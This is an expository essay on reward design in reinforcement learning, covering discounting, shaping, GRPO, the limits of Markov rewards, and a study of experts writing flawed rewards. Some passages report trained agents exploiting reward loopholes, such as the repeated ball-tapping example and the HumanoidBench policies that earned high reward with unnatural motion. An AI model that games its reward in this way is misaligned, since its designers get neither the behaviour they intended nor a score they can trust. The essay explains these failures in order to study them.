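# Reward design as a limit on what reinforcement learning can teach

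## What a reward function does and where it can go wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, a rule gives the result a numerical score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, without anyone showing the system the right move. Engineers have used the method on game-playing programs and simulated robots, and more recently on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The scoring rule is called the *reward function*, and reward design is the work of choosing it. If two behaviours get the same score, training on that score does not favour the better one. The reward function is therefore a plausible cause whenever a trained system does something its makers did not want.

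### States, actions and returns

The learner, or *agent*, is in some *state*, such as a position on a chessboard or the angles of a robot's joints. It picks an *action*. The environment moves to a new state, and the reward function returns a number. Training changes the agent's *policy*, which is its rule for choosing actions. One run from start to finish is an *episode*.

A single reward matters less than one might think, because the agent does not maximise single rewards. It maximises the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones usually counting for less. In the notation of Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, the return from step t is

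Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ (gamma), the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent can collect 1 point now, which ends the episode, or spend ten steps earning nothing and then collect 3. With γ = 0.9 the distant prize is worth 3 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 1.05, so waiting wins narrowly. With γ = 0.8 it is worth about 0.32, and the best policy grabs the single point. The rewards are identical in the two cases and the best behaviour is not.

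The discount factor γ is part of the design, even though it looks like a technical setting. At γ = 0, the agent ignores all rewards after the present step. At γ = 1, it gains nothing by reaching a reward sooner. In Murphy's example of a short corridor with a prize at one end, both directions are then equally good for an agent in the middle cell, because it can always get to the prize eventually. A value in between, such as 0.9, makes the shortest route the best one.

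### Sparse and dense rewards

A reward of 1 for finishing a task and 0 for everything else is *sparse*. Such a reward is fairly hard to get wrong, but it is often very hard to learn from. A robot learning to open a drawer starts by moving more or less at random. It may fail thousands of times in a row, and every failure scores 0, even a near miss. A *dense* reward is given at many steps along the way, for instance whenever the hand gets closer to the handle.

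Adding rewards for intermediate progress is called *shaping*, and it has a well-known hazard. Murphy gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that is rewarded for touching the ball. If the reward is 0.1 for a touch and 1 for a goal, then, ignoring discounting, an agent that repeatedly taps the ball and steps back has collected more reward by the eleventh tap than it would get from a goal. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged if the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any fixed score for states. The agent then gains a bonus when it reaches the ball and loses it when it steps away, so repeated tapping gains nothing, though the designer still has to find a helpful Φ.

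*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study of automated reward writing, describes reward design as a trade-off. Rewards that are easy to optimise tend to drift from what the designer meant, while rewards that match the designer's intent can be too sparse to learn from. In practice, people use trial and error, nicknamed "graduate student descent", in which they propose a reward, train a policy, look at what it does and revise the reward.

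### The reward is not the measure of success

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) showed that the ideal reward can differ from the designer's own measure of success, even when that measure is perfectly clear. They distinguished the reward, which the agent maximises, from fitness, by which an outside judge evaluates the agent's whole life. In reward design for machines, the counterpart of fitness is the *task metric*.

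Their agent lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness went up by one for every step on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking did not directly add to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions and measured the fitness the agent reached under each. Every reward function assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

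Reward functions that depended only on whether the agent was fed did badly. The best reward function in the set gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, 1.0 for being fed but thirsty, and 0.5 for being neither. A person would be unlikely to choose the last two values by hand, but they matter little because the agent was so seldom fed. The important difference was the 0.04 between the first two, which acted as a small penalty for thirst. Every reward function that beat the best purely food-based one penalised thirst, and only a narrow range of penalties worked. If the penalty was too large, the agent avoided thirst but did not eat often enough.

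The result depends on the learner having a limited life. With unlimited experience, the learning algorithm in the experiment would find the best policy for whatever reward it had, and a plain food reward would presumably do much better. Because every real learner is limited, a reward has to help that particular learner succeed as well as define success, and the reward that best defines success may be poor at helping the learner achieve it.

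### The same scheme for language models

A language model writes text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. To treat this as reinforcement learning, take the state to be the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action to be the next token. The new state is just the old text with that token on the end. In the usual set-up, as Murphy lays it out, the reward is zero for every token until the answer is complete, and then the whole answer gets one number. This is about as sparse as a reward can be: a page of working, and a single score at the bottom. (It is also possible to score the intermediate steps. Scoring only the final answer gives an *outcome reward*, and scoring the steps gives a *process reward*.)

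The reward comes from either a program or a trained model. For mathematics and code, a program can often score the work by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running tests. There is no such program for a summary or a poem, so developers train a second model on people's judgments of which answers are better and use its predicted score as the reward. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this kind of training, says that the learned judge teaches "taste" and the program teaches "judgment".

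A score alone does not tell the training algorithm which way to push. Is 0.6 good? It depends on what else the model could have written. A widely used answer is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model answers the same prompt several times, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i, μ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. The result, Aᵢ, is the answer's *advantage*. Take four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0, 1. The average is 0.5, so the answers sit at +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5 relative to it. The standard deviation is also 0.5. Dividing gives advantages of +1, −1, −1, +1. Training then makes the tokens of the first and last answers more likely and the tokens of the middle two less likely.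 (Some software computes the standard deviation with a slightly different formula, which would give ±0.87. As *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a related algorithm, points out, the estimate depends on the convention.)

Several things follow from this bit of arithmetic. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so if the first answer contained a blunder that the model later corrected, training reinforces the blunder along with the correction. Only differences within the group count. Scores of 0.51, 0.49, 0.49 and 0.51 from a learned judge produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0, 1, although the judge may have had no good reason for preferring one answer to another. (Implementations set a floor under σ, but its purpose is to avoid dividing by something very close to zero.)

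If all the answers to a prompt get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, even if the marking is flawless. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, used recorded success rates to calculate how often this would happen in a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems. With eight answers per problem, 44% of the groups would be all correct or all wrong. For a problem that the model solves one time in twenty, the chance that all eight answers fail is about two in three.

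### From a wish to a learned behaviour

Between what somebody hoped for and what a trained system does lie several places where things can go missing. It helps to set them out as a chain:

1. what people want
2. what the designer thinks they want
3. what the designer writes down
4. what the written reward actually pays for
5. what the system learns

A reward function can go wrong because the designer misunderstands what people want. The designer may never have met the users, or may have asked them the wrong question. Writing the code carefully does not fix this misunderstanding.

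A written reward rule leaves out some of what its designer wants. Some omissions may be unavoidable. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, review proofs that the standard form of reward cannot express certain goals. Many omissions have more ordinary causes, and some are deliberate. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero, it rewarded correct final answers and a required layout, but deliberately put no constraint on the reasoning itself. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, which the reward did not penalize. For the successor model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language and accepted slightly worse performance.

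A reward rule can have loopholes because it applies to every behaviour that satisfies it, including those its author never pictured. For example, a rule that tries to make text readable by rewarding the share of words in one language would give full marks to a muddle written entirely in English. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examined the rewards that come with the walking and crawling tasks of HumanoidBench, a set of tests for simulated humanoids. Of 67 trained policies, 9 reached more than 75% of the available reward, and human raters found all 9 unnatural. There were only two raters, both study authors, but a further check depends little on their judgement. The researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned comparable rewards. No learning algorithm was involved, so the fault had to be in the rule.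 The study also used these rewards to grade the policies, which shows that task metrics, since people write them too, can have loopholes of their own.

When a system doesn't learn the behavior its reward favors, the failure is one of learning. The reward may be right but success too rare for the system to find, as with the problems that a model gets wrong eight times out of eight. The algorithm may also introduce a bias of its own. R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, which DeepSeek took as a sign that the model was learning to think for longer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that part of the growth may come from GRPO itself, which divides each answer's contribution by its length. Each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens is therefore penalized a tenth as much as each token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens. If the paper is right, the reward is at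 most partly responsible for the longer answers.

A designer's misunderstandings and omissions can come from *cognitive bias*. Psychologists use the term for a set of named errors of judgment, but in reward design it is more useful to apply it to any habit, named or not, that skews the reward in a predictable direction. Examples include rewarding whatever is easiest to count and rewarding the method the designer would have used. A typing error doesn't count, because it could skew the reward either way.

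To call reward design the bottleneck in reinforcement learning is to claim that better rewards would usually improve these systems more than better algorithms, larger models or more training would. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one run in which a language model wrote eight rewards for teaching a simulated robot arm to press a button. The researchers trained a policy on each reward with the same algorithm for a million steps. The best reward produced 89% success and the worst produced none. This shows that rewards matter, but it is a single run on a single task, and it compares good rewards with bad ones. To show that the reward is the bottleneck, one would also have to hold a decent reward fixed, improve everything else, and find that little changed.

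## Deciding whether a goal can be written as a reward

A designer can write the right reward for a goal only if one exists. Most work in reinforcement learning assumes that one does. This assumption is called the *reward hypothesis*, and its standard wording comes from Richard Sutton, who says that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time.

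A goal could not be written as a single numerical reward if it needed two separate scores, or if it were wrong to judge it by adding up scores over time or averaging over possible outcomes.

Whether every goal can be written as a reward, as the hypothesis claims, depends on what counts as a goal. The hypothesis is easy to prove if a goal is one fixed policy, with a definite action for every state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that the designer can then give a reward of +1 whenever the agent takes the action the policy prescribes and −1 whenever it does anything else, so the desired policy collects the most reward possible. But the designer has to know the right action in every state before writing the reward. A designer who knew this for chess would already have a perfect chess program and would not need to train one.

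### Goals that allow more than one behaviour

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies a looser and more realistic kind of goal, in which the designer has a *set of acceptable policies* and considers all others unacceptable. A reward expresses this goal if every acceptable policy has a higher expected return from the starting state than every unacceptable one. The paper considers only *Markov* rewards, the standard form in reinforcement learning, which depend on the current state and action but not on how the agent got there.

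"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" proves that for some environments and some sets of acceptable policies, no Markov reward can express the goal. The same is true of some goals the designer states by ranking policies or by ranking trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions.

In a blog post on the work, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) describe a robot on a grid with an obstacle in the middle. The goal is to go all the way round the obstacle, in either direction. Suppose some reward made the clockwise and anticlockwise circuits tie for best. Both circuits pass through every square on the ring, so both directions would have to be equally good moves at every square. A robot that shuffled back and forth between two squares forever would then score as well as one that completed the circuit. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going, and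 a Markov reward does not depend on that.

A smaller case is simple enough to prove in full. An agent makes two choices, left or right each time, and the first choice has no effect on the state in which it makes the second. The goal is to make the same choice twice. Let a be the reward at the first step and b the reward at the second, with a subscript for the choice. With discount factor γ, the four possible returns are:

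LL = a_L + γb_L
RR = a_R + γb_R
LR = a_L + γb_R
RL = a_R + γb_L

Add the first two lines, then add the last two. Both sums come to a_L + a_R + γ(b_L + b_R), so

LL + RR = LR + RL.

If LL and RR each scored higher than both LR and RL, the left side would have to be larger than the right, and it never is. So no choice of the four numbers works. A reward of 1 for every left turn ranks LL highest and RR lowest, and rewarding right turns instead reverses that.

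If the state records the first choice, the second step happens in one of two states, "went left" or "went right", and the designer can set a separate reward for each action in each state. Suppose the reward is 1 for going left in the "went left" state, 1 for going right in the "went right" state, and 0 for everything else. Then LL and RR are each worth γ, while LR and RL are worth 0. The proof no longer works because it relied on the second left turn having the same reward in LL as in RL.

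Whether a goal can be written as a reward also depends on how strictly the reward must match the goal. In the same two-step task without the memory, suppose the goal is to go left at least once. A reward of 1 for each left turn gives LL a return of 1 + γ, LR 1, RL γ and RR 0, so all three acceptable policies score higher than RR. If the three acceptable policies must score exactly the same, no reward works, because the equation above would then give RR the same score too. Abel and colleagues consider both standards and find that many goals meet only the looser one.

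To check whether goals that can't be written as a reward are rare, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward, and the share with one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. This shows that the theorem applies to more than a handful of contrived cases, but it is weaker evidence about the goals people actually have, since nobody picks a goal by drawing policies at random.

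### Five conditions on a goal

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives five conditions that determine exactly which goals a Markov reward can express, so a designer can check her own goal against them instead of relying on a list of counterexamples. The conditions apply to her preferences between *histories*, meaning everything that happens to the agent from beginning to end, and between gambles over histories. The first four are the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid down in the 1940s for rational choice under uncertainty.

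1. *Completeness.* For any two outcomes, the designer prefers one or is indifferent. She may like an apple and a banana equally. She may not reply that the two cannot be compared.
2. *Transitivity.* If she prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, she prefers the apple to the chocolate.
3. *Independence.* Suppose she prefers an apple to a banana. Offer her two identical coins: heads on the first wins an apple, heads on the second wins a banana, and tails on either wins chocolate. She must prefer the first coin, however the coins are weighted.
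4. *Continuity.* If a banana lies between an apple and chocolate in her ranking, some gamble between apple and chocolate is exactly as good as a certain banana. A taxi designer who prefers a fast trip to a slow one, but would accept no chance of a crash, however tiny, to get it, violates this condition.
5. *Temporal γ-indifference.* Putting the same extra step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by some factor from 0 to 1. Take the case where the factor is always 1. The agent has an even chance of a wonderful history or a dull one, and a wait must come before one of them. The designer must not care which of the two gets the delay.

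Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward matching the preferences exists if the designer's preferences satisfy all five conditions, and only then. The value u of a history that starts with step t and continues with h has the form

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for the step. The discount γ(t) may vary from step to step, which is a little more freedom than the usual fixed discount allows.

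The goal of turning the same way twice violates the fifth condition. According to the formula, an earlier step can shrink or eliminate the difference between two continuations, but never reverse it. Yet under this goal, going left is better than going right after a left turn and worse after a right turn.

A goal that meets only the first four conditions can still be written as a reward, but that reward may depend on the whole history. The designer sets the reward at each step to the amount by which that step changed the value of the history so far. The fifth condition is therefore needed only to guarantee a reward without memory.

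Whether the hypothesis holds now depends on whether goals satisfy all five conditions, and that question remains open. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) object to completeness in particular, because a walk on the beach and a breakfast may have no common measure, nor may happiness and justice. Their practical point, which holds even if everything is comparable in the end, is that writing down a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five conditions. A designer who doesn't know how to trade safety against time will still produce a reward that sets an exchange rate between them, and training will use that rate.

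Real people often break these axioms, which is a common objection. Bowling and colleagues reply that how a person behaves is separate from what she is trying to achieve. Their theorem concerns goals that someone can state rationally, and a designer at least has the chance to do that.

### Several objectives, aversion to risk, and keeping options open

The five conditions are hard to check directly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, examined when a single Markov reward can replace each of three familiar kinds of task. They require the reward to rank all policies correctly, which is stricter than requiring it to rank the best policy first. The stricter test is sensible because training in a complicated environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

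A designer may have several rewards and a rule for trading them off. Skalse and Abate proved that a single reward can reproduce the rule's ranking of policies only if the rule amounts to a fixed weighted sum of those rewards. Except in degenerate cases, this excludes putting one objective strictly ahead of another, judging a policy by its worst score, counting how many targets it meets, and maximising one score once another has reached a threshold.

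A current example shows what gets lost. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes the training of a language model that searches for information before it answers. One score, from 0 to 1, measures the answer, and another, also from 0 to 1, measures progress in finding the right material. The reward is the first plus 0.25 times the second. With that weight, a fully correct answer always outranks a completely wrong one, however good the search was. One might conclude that accuracy comes first. Now compare whole policies. Suppose one answers 50% of questions correctly and makes no measurable progress in its searches, while another answers 49% correctly and searches perfectly. They average 0.50 and 0.74. The guarantee about single answers does not carry over to averages, so training would give up a little accuracy for a lot of search progress. (That may be a good bargain. It is not what "accuracy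 first" means.)

A limit on average energy use causes a related difficulty. Bowling and colleagues discuss a taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy. Suppose a fast trip scores 10 with passengers and uses 3 units of energy, while a slow one scores 4 and uses 1 unit. If the taxi may use at most 2 units per trip on average, the best policy is to drive fast on exactly half the trips, for an average score of 7. A single reward can make this policy tie for best, but it can't make it the only best policy. If the reward subtracts 3 per unit of energy from the score, both kinds of trip are worth 1. Every mixture is then equally good, including driving fast every time, which exceeds the energy limit. With any other penalty per unit, one kind of trip is better and the taxi should always make it.

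This goal breaks the independence condition. When the two options are compared alone, the slow trip is preferred because the fast one exceeds the energy budget. When each is mixed half and half with slow trips, the fast option comes within budget and is preferred. One could reply, with von Neumann and Morgenstern, that such preferences are irrational and that the designer should decide what energy is worth, but that is not very persuasive for a battery with a fixed capacity.

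Most people are averse to risk and would take a certain 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, though the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this by applying a curve that flattens out, such as a square root or a logarithm, to the total. The square root of 5 is about 2.24, while the gamble averages about 1.66, so the certain 5 is the better choice. Skalse and Abate asked whether a designer could replace a Markov reward with another whose returns are the original returns with such a curve applied. The designer cannot do this if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and the new reward has to work for every conceivable sequence of states and actions. Under those conditions, the only changes that keep the order of the returns are multiplying them all by a positive constant and adding another constant. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the agent has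 already won, and a Markov reward doesn't take past winnings into account. A suitable reward can exist in particular environments, but finding it takes detailed knowledge of the environment.

"You should always be able to return to the start" is an instruction about what is possible, and the agent need never actually go back. Skalse and Abate call such tasks *modal*. In any one known environment, an ordinary reward can express the instruction, because the designer can work out which states have a route back and penalise the others. If somebody then locks a door on one of those routes, the reward is wrong. No single reward expresses the task in all environments, unless the task did not really depend on what was possible. Abel and colleagues found something similar for sets of acceptable policies. A goal may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works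 in all of them.

### Is one number enough?

The best-known defence of reward as a foundation is *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021), which proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities, including perception, language and social intelligence, can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. For example, a squirrel that maximises its food has to find nuts and remember where it put them, and a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness has to recognise a dirty plate. On this view, nobody has to design a separate objective for each ability, because maximising a simple reward in a rich enough world requires all of them.

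Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that an agent with several separate rewards is a better basis for general intelligence. They argue from feasibility and safety, and also from biology. They quote a passage in which Silver and colleagues say that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk. Silver and colleagues prefer this general approach, and regard methods that use several objectives or treat risk specially as solutions for particular cases.

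Both sides are partly right about risk, because requiring a reward to be a single number is a different restriction from requiring it to be Markov. A designer can make an agent averse to risk with a single number by waiting until the end and then giving a reward equal to the square root of the total. But that reward depends on the whole history, or on a running total added to the state. Silver and colleagues are right about rewards of this kind, and this does not conflict with Skalse and Abate's theorem about rewards that are Markov in the original state. The critics have a stronger case on multiple objectives. A single number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, as Silver and colleagues maintain, but a strict priority or a budget on averages is not a weighted combination.

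The larger disagreement is partly about different questions. *Reward is enough* is about whether maximising a reward would produce intelligent abilities. A reward might do that and still leave out much of what its designer cared about. For example, the squirrel's reward is enough to produce a clever squirrel, but it doesn't account for where a gardener wants the nuts buried.

### Repairs and their costs

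The simplest fix is to add memory to the state, as with the record of the first turn. This also handles a case that Bowling and colleagues describe, in which an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the designer cares enough about a steady total, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, which requires the state to include the first number. However, each fact added to the state multiplies the number of states in which the agent has to learn what to do.

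*Reward machines* keep this under control. A reward machine is a small diagram of stages, each with its own reward function. Events in the environment move the agent from one stage to the next. The two-step goal would need three stages: nothing chosen yet, went left, and went right. A designer can read and check the diagram more easily than most reward code. But a machine with a fixed number of stages can count only up to a fixed limit. It can require three visits to A followed by three visits to B, but not any number of visits to A followed by the same number to B.

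Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, gave reward machines variables that store numbers. In their test, an agent on a grid of letters read a number N at A, then had to visit B, then C, and then visit D N times. Agents using this method learned the task for every N from 1 to 10. Earlier counting machines, set up for numbers up to 3, failed above 3. They could have been set up for more, but their specification grows with the range of numbers it covers. With stored numbers, however, the set of possible states can be infinite, and the usual guarantee that simple learning algorithms reach the best policy no longer applies.

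In the same paper, when the reward depended on the stage of the task but the agent could not observe the stage, it failed to learn reliably even with N fixed at 1. Stepping onto C sometimes earned a reward and sometimes a penalty, for no reason the agent could detect. When a reward rule keeps track of history, the agent therefore needs access to the same record.

Adding memory doesn't help with the taxi's energy budget, because the budget applies to an average over many trips, which a record of a single trip can't show. The designer has to keep the objectives separate and use an algorithm built for constraints or for several rewards. Most of these algorithms solve one particular kind of trade-off, and the designer still has to decide what the trade-off should be.

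Nobody has found a form of objective that avoids all these limits. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying a goal. The most expressive ones are probably intractable to optimise in general. None of the more practical ones can express everything the others can. Reward machines, logical formulas about time, long-run average reward and two other forms can each express some task that the other four cannot. Markov reward is popular as much for its convenience as for its expressive power. Abel and Ho note that it fits neatly into a wide range of existing planning and learning algorithms.

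### What changes for language models

A language model's state is the text so far, so it already contains whatever part of the history is in writing. A reward on the finished transcript can depend on any feature of it, such as whether the conclusion follows from the third paragraph or whether the model kept a promise it made at the start. It can also express the goal "make the same choice twice". The Markov limit, which accounts for the robot on the grid and much of the difficulty with risk, therefore mostly doesn't apply to language models.

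Some goals can't be written as a reward on a single transcript, mostly because they concern things outside it. A designer may want the model to give the same medical advice whichever answer the user seems to be hoping for. One transcript contains only one version of the question, so it can't show what the model would have written in reply to the other. This is close to Skalse and Abate's modal tasks. The designer can run both versions and score the replies together, but the reward then applies to a pair of transcripts instead of one. Long-running agents that discard or summarise old text add another problem, because a reward based on their current state can't depend on history that the state no longer holds.

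The restriction to averages does not fall away. Write p(y) for the probability that the model gives answer y to some prompt, and r(y) for the reward of that answer. The expected reward is

p(y₁)r(y₁) + p(y₂)r(y₂) + p(y₃)r(y₃) + …

This is a weighted average of the rewards, linear in the probabilities, so it can never exceed the largest reward. Giving the highest-scoring answer every time is therefore always among the best policies. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) makes the same observation about animals. An objective based on a single reward always has a best policy with no randomness, whereas a forager with a limit on risk may do best to forage only half the time.

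Suppose people ask a model to name their cats, and the designer would like some variety among three equally good names. If each name earns a reward of 1, a model that suggests all three equally often averages 1, but so does a model that always suggests Felix. If the designer raises the reward for a neglected name, the best policy is to suggest that name every time. An even spread can at most tie with other policies, as in the taxi example, so no fixed reward on single answers makes it the unique best policy. The tie also doesn't protect variety the model already has, because the reward does nothing to correct a drift towards Felix during training.

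This holds even with a perfect reward and tireless, unbiased judges, so it is separate from any loss of variety caused by raters' tastes. It also concerns the spread of answers across many runs. The case is different when a model states a probability in its answer, because a scoring rule can reward it for stating that probability honestly within a single transcript.

Something has to be added to the expected reward to get variety. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. With the most common penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the unique best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

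p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

where p_ref(y) is the reference model's probability and β is the strength of the penalty. If the three names earn the same reward, they keep the proportions they had in the reference model. If one name earns 1 more than another and β is 0.5, its odds against the other rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. So the spread survives, but it is the reference model's spread. If the old model said Felix nine times for every time it said anything else, the new one will too. A bonus for randomness as such avoids this dependence, but it also favours spreading probability over nonsense.

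Alternatively, the designer can score answers together by sampling two names independently and giving a reward of 1 if both are good and they differ. If the model gives only the three good names, the expected reward is 1 minus the sum of their squared probabilities. It is 0 for a model that always says Felix and reaches its maximum of 2/3 when the three names are equally likely, which is now the unique best policy. The drawback is that the reward belongs to the pair, so the training algorithm has to divide the credit between the two answers.

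### No reward exists, or nobody can write it

Saying that a goal "can't be captured by a reward" can mean two different things. The first is that no reward of the permitted form makes the desired behaviour optimal. This is a mathematical claim, and sometimes it can be proved in four lines. If the claim is true, more work on the same kind of reward won't help, and the designer has to change the form by adding memory, a constraint or a penalty on the distribution.

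The second complaint is that a suitable reward exists but nobody knows how to write it down. An experiment by Abel and colleagues gives a small example. They have an efficient algorithm for small environments that takes a set of acceptable policies and either returns a reward for it or determines that none exists. They applied it to a standard test grid of twelve squares, with a flag to reach and a fire to avoid, on which the agent sometimes slips sideways. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. The algorithm found a suitable reward, and the agent quickly learned an acceptable policy from it. The reward people normally use on this grid, +1 for the flag and −1 for the fire, looks like the obvious way to write the task, but it led to slightly different behaviour from the acceptable policies.

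The algorithm does not help with larger problems because it needs a complete description of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies. Even a problem with 20 states and 4 actions has about a trillion policies to classify as acceptable or unacceptable.

For language models, a reward that expresses the goal usually exists, but it can be hard to write down. If a reward may depend on the whole transcript, one exists for any goal that amounts to preferring some transcripts to others, provided the preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The reward gives better transcripts higher numbers. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, too many to score one by one. The designer therefore needs a rule or a trained model that gives sensible scores to texts nobody has read. For example, the goal "Explain this proof so that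 a first-year student can follow it" doesn't obviously break any of the axioms. There is a function that scores every possible explanation correctly, but no one knows how to write it out.

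## Errors people make when they turn a goal into numbers

Designers sometimes write a wrong reward even for a task where a correct one fits on a single line. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning to write a reward for a small task of this kind. In the hardest version, the best policy under 16 of the 30 rewards was not the behaviour their designers wanted.

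### A small task with a known answer

The task was a variant of Hungry Thirsty, the grid with food in one corner and water in another that Singh and colleagues used. As before, a thirsty agent can't eat, and the goal is to be hungry on as few steps as possible. This agent lives for only 200 steps. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. On every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks.

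A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, which Booth and colleagues list in the order [hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, fed but thirsty, fed and not thirsty]. One correct answer is [0, 0, 1, 1], which gives the agent a point for every step on which it is fed. An ordinary Markov reward can therefore express the goal, so any failure must have another cause.

The participants came from four American research universities. Seventeen were PhD students, five were master's students, seven were advanced undergraduates and one was a postdoctoral researcher. To count as an expert in the study, a participant needed only to have passed one thorough course on reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings while talking aloud. The ten whose agents spent the most time fed would earn a $10 bonus.

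To check a submitted reward, the researchers did not train an agent on it. They used *value iteration*, a method that calculates a nearly optimal policy directly from a full description of the environment, so a failure to learn could not make a good reward look bad. They calculated one policy from the participant's reward and discount factor and another from [0, 0, 1, 1], and ran each for 100 test episodes. The reward was valid for a layout if both policies kept the agent fed equally well. (A poorly chosen discount factor could therefore also cause a failure.)

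Of the 30 rewards, 25 (83%) were valid when food and water were in neighbouring corners, and 14 (47%) were valid when they were as far apart as possible. After seeing the first 12 participants struggle with a grid of 36 squares, the researchers gave the other 18 a grid of 16 squares, but 8 of those 18 still submitted a reward that failed in the hardest layout.

Nearly all the participants (97%) added rewards for something other than being fed. This was unnecessary, because every algorithm available to them could learn from [0, 0, 1, 1], which rewards only being fed.

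### Judging states one at a time

Most participants (83%) set their numbers by ranking the four conditions from best to worst. One of them, P25, thought being fed and not thirsty was best and gave it 1, and thought being hungry and thirsty was worst and gave it −1. P25 also thought it was better to be free of thirst than free of hunger, and so gave 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 to being thirsty but not hungry.

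The best policy for this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the reward sounds sensible. A rough comparison of two policies on the smaller grid shows why. The food and water there are 3 steps apart in the easiest layout and 9 in the hardest, because walls lengthen the route. Under the first policy, the agent stays at the water, hungry but never thirsty, and collects 0.3 per step. Under the second, it drinks, walks to the food, eats until it is thirsty and walks back. The agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, so thirst returns after about ten steps on average, and the comparison assumes exactly ten.

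| One round trip | 3 steps apart | 9 steps apart |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to the food, hungry (0.3 per step) | 3 steps: 0.9 | 9 steps: 2.7 |
| Eating (1.0 per step) | 7 steps: 7.0 | 1 step: 1.0 |
| Walking back, hungry and thirsty (−1.0 per step) | 3 steps: −3.0 | 9 steps: −9.0 |
| Total | 4.9 over 13 steps | −5.3 over 19 steps |
| Average per step | 0.38 | −0.28 |
| Staying at the water, per step | 0.30 | 0.30 |

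At distance 3, the round trip is worth slightly more than staying put, but at distance 9 it is worth much less, because the agent spends nearly half its time hungry and thirsty to get one meal. Under [0, 0, 1, 1], the round trip is better at both distances because an agent that stays at the water never eats.

The calculation ignores discounting, the step spent drinking, the moment after a meal when the agent is fed but thirsty, and every policy except these two. Its crudest assumption is that thirst comes on a fixed schedule. If thirst instead begins at random and the agent turns back as soon as it is thirsty, the round trip averages about 0.32 at distance 3 and −0.08 at distance 9, and the preferred policy still changes.

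P25's ranking describes how good it is to be in each condition for a moment. But the agent maximises a total, so it also matters how long it spends in each condition and what it must go through to reach a better one. About 30% of participants mentioned considerations like these. One of them, P23, said it was a mistake to give a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, because the agent would stay at the water to collect it instead of looking for food. Yet P23's own reward, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], also gives a positive reward in that condition, and it fails when food and water are in opposite corners.

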